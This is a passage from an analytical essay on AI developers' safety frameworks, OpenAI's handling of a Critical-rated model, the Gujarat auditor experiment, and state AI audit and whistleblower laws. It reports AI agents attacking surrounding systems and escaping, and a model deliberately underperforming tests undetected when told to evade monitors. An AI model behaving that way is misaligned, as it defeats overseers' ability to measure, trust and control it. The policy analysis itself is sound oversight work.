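Kaplan's argument is closer to clear-eyed risk-taking than to motivated optimism, because it does not depend on the risk being low. Motivated optimism could still affect the belief that stopping unilaterally would achieve nothing, since that belief suits people who want to continue. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise, so their existence was not new evidence, but their speed and governments' failure to restrain them may have been.

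If the leaders of two companies adopted the new condition for delay and each thought the other was ahead, neither company would have to delay, however dangerous they believed their models were.

### OpenAI's limits and who applies them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the High level in any area needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

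Some of the limits are hard to apply. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but OpenAI gives no number for "many". For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that AI has cut the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and kept it there for several months. That sign would appear only after months of the acceleration the halt is meant to prevent, though OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, an AI research scientist better than any human.

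An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a limit. Reviewers need some discretion because a test can be faulty, but it also lets them look harder for faults when a result is unwelcome.

The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without consulting it, though the board can reverse the decision. Optimal expectations would support this arrangement, because someone with the power to prevent a disaster loses more by ignoring the risk. Mayraz's account would count against it, because it gives the decision to one of the people with the most to gain from a launch.

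The biological tests for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much judgment goes into a limit that looks precise. In one test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI set the Critical limit at a score of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called the figure preliminary. Astra scored 0.40. Three of the four tests for this level were new, and OpenAI published their limits alongside Astra's scores, so it is hard for outsiders to know which came first. Convenient limits probably didn't decide the outcome, because Astra fell far short of all three. It came closer on the older test, scoring 0.528 against a limit of 0.600.

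OpenAI also followed a rule that was inconvenient for it. Astra scored 63 percent on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80 percent threshold for High. But OpenAI counted the model's many refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90 percent. The company had done the same with earlier models, so it had not invented the rule to get a particular result for Astra.

### What the 2025 revision loosened

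OpenAI's first framework ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The revised framework allowed the company to release a model rated High if it had suitable safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI measured that remaining risk by repeating its ability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now calls flawed.

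OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it said persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. The first framework had set a Critical level for a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reason unconvincing. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new document clearer and better structured but not "much of a commitment", because it didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

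Another clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area where a rival developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The last condition prevents two companies with this clause from undercutting each other indefinitely, because the less careful one may not weaken its safeguards further. A third company with no such rule could still lead both to lower theirs. The condition about overall risk also allows small increases to add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's release has created a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and every other company that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each could call its own addition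 too small to matter, but ten of them would raise the risk to 15 percent.

The clause also makes OpenAI's safeguards depend on its opinion of other companies. As in the earlier example of two companies that receive a warning, one company's carelessness gives the other a reason to be careless. Staff who exaggerate a rival's recklessness, as Coxon suspected some did, would think they had that reason before the evidence justified it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause for Astra, since it justified the release in its announcements by the strength of its own safeguards.

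### The first Critical model

Astra was the first model to test the halt rule.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
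| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the evaluations came from the past few days and that it had reached its conclusion the night before. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it acted because it couldn't rule out the danger. A team determined to launch could instead have spent weeks questioning the tests.

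The pause was narrower than a halt, because Astra work that met the new controls could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring a slowdown. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards and so no longer had to halt. But the published framework's examples of safeguards were for High models, so the company had a written rule for halting without a published standard for resuming. It worked out that standard over the following weeks, while Astra was delayed, and then judged that Astra met it.

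In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The framework also deserves only part of the credit for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, links the two-week training pause specifically to the attack, so OpenAI might have paused that training without any framework. The evidence about Astra did lead to stricter controls on Astra itself, and OpenAI reported that the new security standards came at great cost and delayed its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to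 the computing needed to run the models it covered.

The decision to release Astra is harder to assess. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, the company added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures in tests did not establish that a model was reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Any low score is therefore weaker evidence, although nobody had shown that Astra would do this unprompted.

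OpenAI disclosed these problems itself. Within a week of the launch, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning that companies might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable, as Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's leaders could still have been too hopeful about their safeguards. If each member of the Safety Advisory Group had privately recorded an estimate of the remaining risk before the release, those estimates would have helped to show whether the leaders were.

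### The decision not to release GPT-6.1

On September 28, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected the launch to be delayed. A delay would cost less than abandoning the model, but either would be expensive for a company under pressure to keep improving its products. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars.

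The decision counts against the idea that OpenAI's leaders always find a reason to launch. It is weaker evidence that a written rule stopped them, because "the bar" could mean a published limit or a standard that managers chose at the time. The leaders also had other reasons for caution. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training for the second time in three months (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*), so another failure could have hurt the company more than a late product.

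Companies also have more reason to publicise the launches they stop than the warnings they overrule. OpenAI's framework already requires staff to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. If the company published how often the group advised against a release and how often the chief executive went ahead anyway, outsiders could see whether the rules had any effect on decisions made in private.

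### New evidence or a wish?

A company that never changed its safety framework would soon be following bad rules, because tests go out of date and models develop abilities that nobody expected. Outsiders therefore need a way to distinguish a revision that responds to new evidence from one that makes a launch easier.

| What to check | If the company learned something | If the company wanted a different answer |
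|---|---|---|
| Timing | The evidence is newer than the old rule, and staff wrote the revision before they knew the next model's results | The evidence is old, or staff noticed it only when a model came near the limit |
| Direction | The same review tightens some rules that are costly to the company | Costly rules only get looser |
| Older models | The new rule changes the verdict on some of them too | The new rule changes the verdict only on the model awaiting release |
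| The company's stated reason | The company also acts on it when doing so is expensive | The company forgets it when it becomes inconvenient |

None of these signs is conclusive. Staff often discover that a limit is badly written when a model gets close to it, so an honest revision can come at a suspicious time. A company could also tighten a few rules that are easy to follow so that a revision that loosens another rule looks balanced.

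The timing of Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 looks bad. Its February 2026 revision is more mixed, because it loosened the promise to pause but added risk reports and provision for outside review. The last sign offers a better test. If Anthropic loosened its promise because rivals would carry on regardless, it should be willing to stop when they stop. OpenAI's pause in August was too short and limited to test this.

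OpenAI has tightened its monitoring at considerable expense, which doesn't look like wishful thinking. But it is rewriting its framework just after a model crossed the highest limit for the first time, so the main thing to watch is its new definition of Critical. If Astra would no longer count as Critical under that definition, OpenAI should have to explain what it has learned since September.

Frequent changes make all this harder to follow. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026, according to the changelog in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's list of versions includes a marked-up copy showing the changes for each of the three that followed 3.0. It includes none for version 3.0, which changed the most, perhaps because so little of the old text survived.

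A company could make its revisions more credible by letting stricter rules take effect immediately and looser ones only after the next major release. Weakening a rule would then not help staff with the model they are working on. The company would sometimes have to follow a bad rule for one extra model, which seems a minor drawback. Some laws now require large developers to publish frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) has written a separate document to show how it complies. OpenAI describes some practices in its Preparedness Framework as going beyond those laws, and is presumably still free to change those practices.

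### A limit for several companies at once

Kaplan's reason for abandoning the promise to pause was that Anthropic would be pausing alone. An agreement among rivals could remove that objection. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the leading companies, combined with government measures to change their incentives and help monitor them. It promised concrete proposals for controlling the pace of development.

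Under such an agreement, companies could set limits on how capable their models may become, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The companies would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

One possible measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next)

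A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-20 chance has a perplexity of 20. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so an agreement could forbid a company to go below a set value until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. Perplexity leaves much less room for hopeful interpretation than a phrase such as "many hardened real-world critical systems".

But perplexity misses much of what makes a model dangerous. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make it much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Reinforcement learning is also the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August.

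A similar difficulty affects any rule of this kind. A precise number is hard to reinterpret, but a company can easily satisfy it without becoming safer. A broad description of dangerous abilities is harder to game, but someone has to judge whether a model fits it. Using several measures together, and halting if a model crossed the limit on any of them, would make gaming harder without adding much discretion. It would also cause more false alarms, which the companies would have to accept.

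A joint limit would not remove motivated reasoning from the negotiations, because each company could sincerely prefer the measure that puts its own models furthest from the limit. The best time to choose a measure is before anyone has calculated the scores, but each company can easily calculate the perplexity of its own models.

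## Who checks the developer: an audit experiment and new state laws

A company that writes its own safety framework usually also judges whether it has complied. An outside auditor could do this instead, but the company being audited normally pays the auditor. The hired advisers in the valuation experiment favoured their clients even though they would have earned more by being accurate. A field experiment in India tested whether auditors report more truthfully when the company no longer chooses or pays them.

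### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

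Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years at about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work. Other factories reported paying about $480 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
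- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise measurements at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 percent of readings for particles in chimney smoke were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent were over it. The auditors' figures also bunched between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

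| Share of smoke readings just under the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories in the reform | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings at the ordinary factories falsely showed that the factory was within the limit. The reform cut these false readings by about 80 percent.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings at factories under the audit reform were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories outside the reform. When Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings, the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

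The dirtiest factories had the most reason to clean up, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a factory's utilities made up over 70 percent of the regulator's responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but fewer than 10 percent of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them.

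### Lying, not looking and wishful thinking

The ordinary auditors seem mostly to have misreported knowingly. Many charged too little to pay for the measurements, so some probably never took them. Wishful thinking would not explain why so many reported figures were just under the legal limit, though it might lead an auditor to trust a low reading too readily. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a reformed factory than at an ordinary one. The reform therefore changed how the same firms behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

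This makes the Gujarat experiment better evidence about people who report what they don't believe, as the German banks apparently did, than about motivated optimism. An AI auditor might sincerely come to share a client's view of an ambiguous test. Random assignment and central payment should help with that too, because the auditor would no longer work for the developer, but nobody measured what the Gujarat auditors privately believed.

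The experiment also cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because the factories received all three together. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy a year later, reported pollution at the reformed factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports elsewhere stayed flat. The bonus therefore probably had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise it separately. In the experiments on shocks and losses, pay reduced bias only when people could gather better evidence, which pollution auditors could do by taking the measurements.

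Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Auditors who earn more but face no checks can pocket the extra money. Auditors who face checks but need the factory to rehire them still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. A law that copies only one part of the reform may therefore not produce the same result.

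### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of advanced AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits beginning in 2028 for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take an extremely large amount of computing to train.

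| Feature of the reformed Gujarat system | In Illinois | What the Illinois law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses the auditor | Absent | The developer hires an auditor each year |
| A common fund pays the auditor | Absent | The developer may pay the auditor directly |
| A fixed fee covers the cost of the work | Absent | The fee can be any amount but cannot depend on the result |
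| The company cannot replace the auditor | Absent | No limit on dismissing or changing auditors |
| Someone else repeats some of the measurements | Absent | No repeat checks |
| Accurate auditors earn more | Absent | No reward for accuracy and no penalty for a careless auditor |
| The regulator receives the auditor's report | Partly present | The developer sends a redacted copy |

The ordinary Gujarat system failed even with two safeguards that Illinois lacks. Illinois does not certify auditors or limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same one.

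The Illinois law mainly defines independence as neither the developer nor the auditor having a financial interest in the other. This stops an audit firm from owning the developer's shares, but it does not seem to cover the auditor's hope of being hired again. An audit firm with three equally large clients would risk a third of its income by offending one of them. The auditor must also disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, but the law does not clearly bar someone who still holds shares from an old job at the developer from working on the audit.

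The rules on access are stronger. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could find out how often the chief executive went against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking, which would make the auditor's work hard to check later.

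The developer sees the report before the public does. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have made the auditor send a fair summary straight to the attorney general, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). This would have prevented a hopeful developer from softening the findings.

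Auditors in Illinois mainly judge whether a developer has complied with the law, though the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes their work as safety audits. To judge compliance, they largely check that the developer wrote, published and followed a safety framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass. They must also assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework. Such an audit might have revealed before June 2026 that OpenAI's staff were unsure who could stop a test.

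A yearly audit will usually come too late to change a launch. OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical hacking ability and released it less than four weeks later. Expecting an audit could still affect the decision to launch, because in Bénabou's model people have less reason to deny bad news that will resurface anyway.

Illinois could copy more of the Gujarat reform with few administrative changes. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors itself. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license auditors but developers would still hire them, and reports that Virginia has told officials to study a similar idea. Licensing alone would probably not be enough, since the auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat were certified.

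### What the other legal duties could correct

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's equivalent, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Neither law requires an audit, but both impose most of the Illinois law's other duties.

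| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

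Published frameworks make it only slightly harder for an optimistic team to change a rule during a decision. All three laws let a company revise its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A team could loosen a rule, launch a model and explain the change afterwards. The laws also penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks but set no minimum standard for them, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

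All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A sincerely overoptimistic developer meets the good-faith condition, unlike one that lies, but can still break the law if its optimism was unreasonable. However, there is so little evidence about future AI systems that a court might accept a very wide range of estimates as reasonable.

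Incident reporting requirements address bad news that staff ignore or keep to themselves. California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours, which can begin as soon as the company knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. The New York and Illinois rule works better when a company is in denial, because the company can't gain time just by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion.

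However, the definition of an incident is so narrow that the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. Nobody died, and the damage was apparently far below the $1 billion that would count as a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack qualified. An earlier version of California's bill, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), also counted a loss of control that caused only financial damage.

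All three laws require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This includes models a company never plans to release, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But developers do the assessments themselves, so if their staff are too optimistic, the summaries will understate the risk.

Penalties are meant for companies that understand a risk and take it anyway, and these penalties look too small. California's maximum is $1 million, and every company that must publish a framework earns more than that in a day. Legislators lowered the maximum from a proposed $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the factories in the year before the experiment.

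These duties do little to address selection. If a company attracts only people who think the risk is low, it can publish a framework and report incidents on time while its staff sincerely underestimate the danger.

### The price of speaking up

California and Illinois bar AI companies from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to managers. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This requirement could be one of the laws' most useful provisions, because warnings did not reach top leaders before either the Challenger launch or the Hugging Face attack. A quarterly report could still come too late, since OpenAI first saw the agents' message board less than seven weeks before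 the attack.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not qualify. California's bill also covered contractors until an amendment removed them. These provisions don't protect anyone who takes a warning to the press or posts it online.

California also gives employees more help in court than Illinois does. Once an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can recover legal fees and ask a judge for temporary relief. The Illinois law has none of these provisions and creates no right to sue, so employees there would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses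 the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits California with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights, but finds the protections inadequate.

People who really disagree are worth protecting because companies can't easily create a substitute. In Bénabou's model, organisations have a reason to appoint a devil's advocate, but experiments suggest that an assigned critic is less effective than a sincere one. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 201 managers and other employees to make a decision in groups of three. Groups whose members all started with the same preference tended to look for information that supported it. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments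 for their original view.

A release team might therefore do better to include an engineer who already doubts the launch than to ask a supporter to play the critic. But participants in these experiments lost nothing by disagreeing, while an AI engineer may have a fortune at stake.

Companies usually give employees their shares in instalments over several years, and employees who leave lose their unvested shares, the ones they have not yet earned. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks that issuing a formal warning would raise the chance of losing the job by 10 percentage points. The warning would cost the engineer $300,000 on average, or $900,000 if the company's value tripled. Speaking up therefore becomes more expensive as the company succeeds, which may also be when its systems become more dangerous.

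That price could keep someone who sees the danger clearly from speaking up. It could also distort what people believe, because an engineer who decides that nothing is wrong can keep the shares without feeling guilty.

Exit agreements can further discourage employees from speaking out. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee's silence meant approval. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. California and Illinois now ban contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but a promise not to criticise a company in public could apparently still be legal.

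A company could reduce the financial risk of speaking up by promising to hand over all of an employee's shares if it dismissed them within a year of a safety warning. Employees would still want to believe in the company, because their shares would be worth more if it did well. Paying safety reviewers entirely in cash would help with both problems, but it would not make them neutral, since the hired advisers were biased even when paid a flat fee.

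### Where the comparison with factories breaks down

Few people are qualified to audit an advanced AI company. In July 2025, the California committee proposed yearly audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the "nascent" auditing industry time to grow, and the legislature later dropped them. Illinois will start audits in 2028. Its auditors must have experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of advanced models, and many of these experts have worked for the companies they would check or may want to later.

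Random assignment would also offer less protection in such a small market, because the same auditors and developers would be paired repeatedly. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. A state could appoint an AI auditor for, say, three years and bar the developer from ending the contract early.

Pollution is much easier to measure than AI risk. In Gujarat, engineers could return to the same chimney with the same kind of equipment, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. A state could check part of an AI audit in a similar way by having a second team rerun some of the company's tests on the same version of the model. It could also check records to see whether OpenAI staff paused activity within 30 minutes of a severe alert, as the company's new rules require. But there is no equivalent way to check an estimate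 of the chance that a future system will cause a catastrophe.

Paying auditors for accuracy could therefore draw them towards questions they can check and away from more important ones. This is the best argument for Illinois's narrow audits, because auditors can usually judge more clearly whether a company followed its own rule than whether the rule was strict enough.

Auditors can also have hopes and loyalties. An auditor known for warning about AI may look harder for danger, and one who shares the developers' belief that stopping would achieve nothing may excuse the same things they do. Random assignment cannot correct an outlook that all the available auditors share. A state could give the same evidence to two auditors who had publicly disagreed about AI risk, and keep them apart until both had reported. Agreement between them would be more convincing than agreement between two auditors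 who already thought alike.

Too much caution can also do harm. Critics cited in the California committee's analysis argue that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. Delaying a model could also slow medical research or leave defences against hackers weaker. If a state punishes auditors for missing a danger but never for raising a false alarm, they will raise too many false alarms. False alarms matter less in the Illinois audits, because the auditor can recommend changes but cannot stop a launch. If a state gave auditors that power, it would also need to check the launches they blocked, for example by having a second team repeat the tests that caused the alarm.
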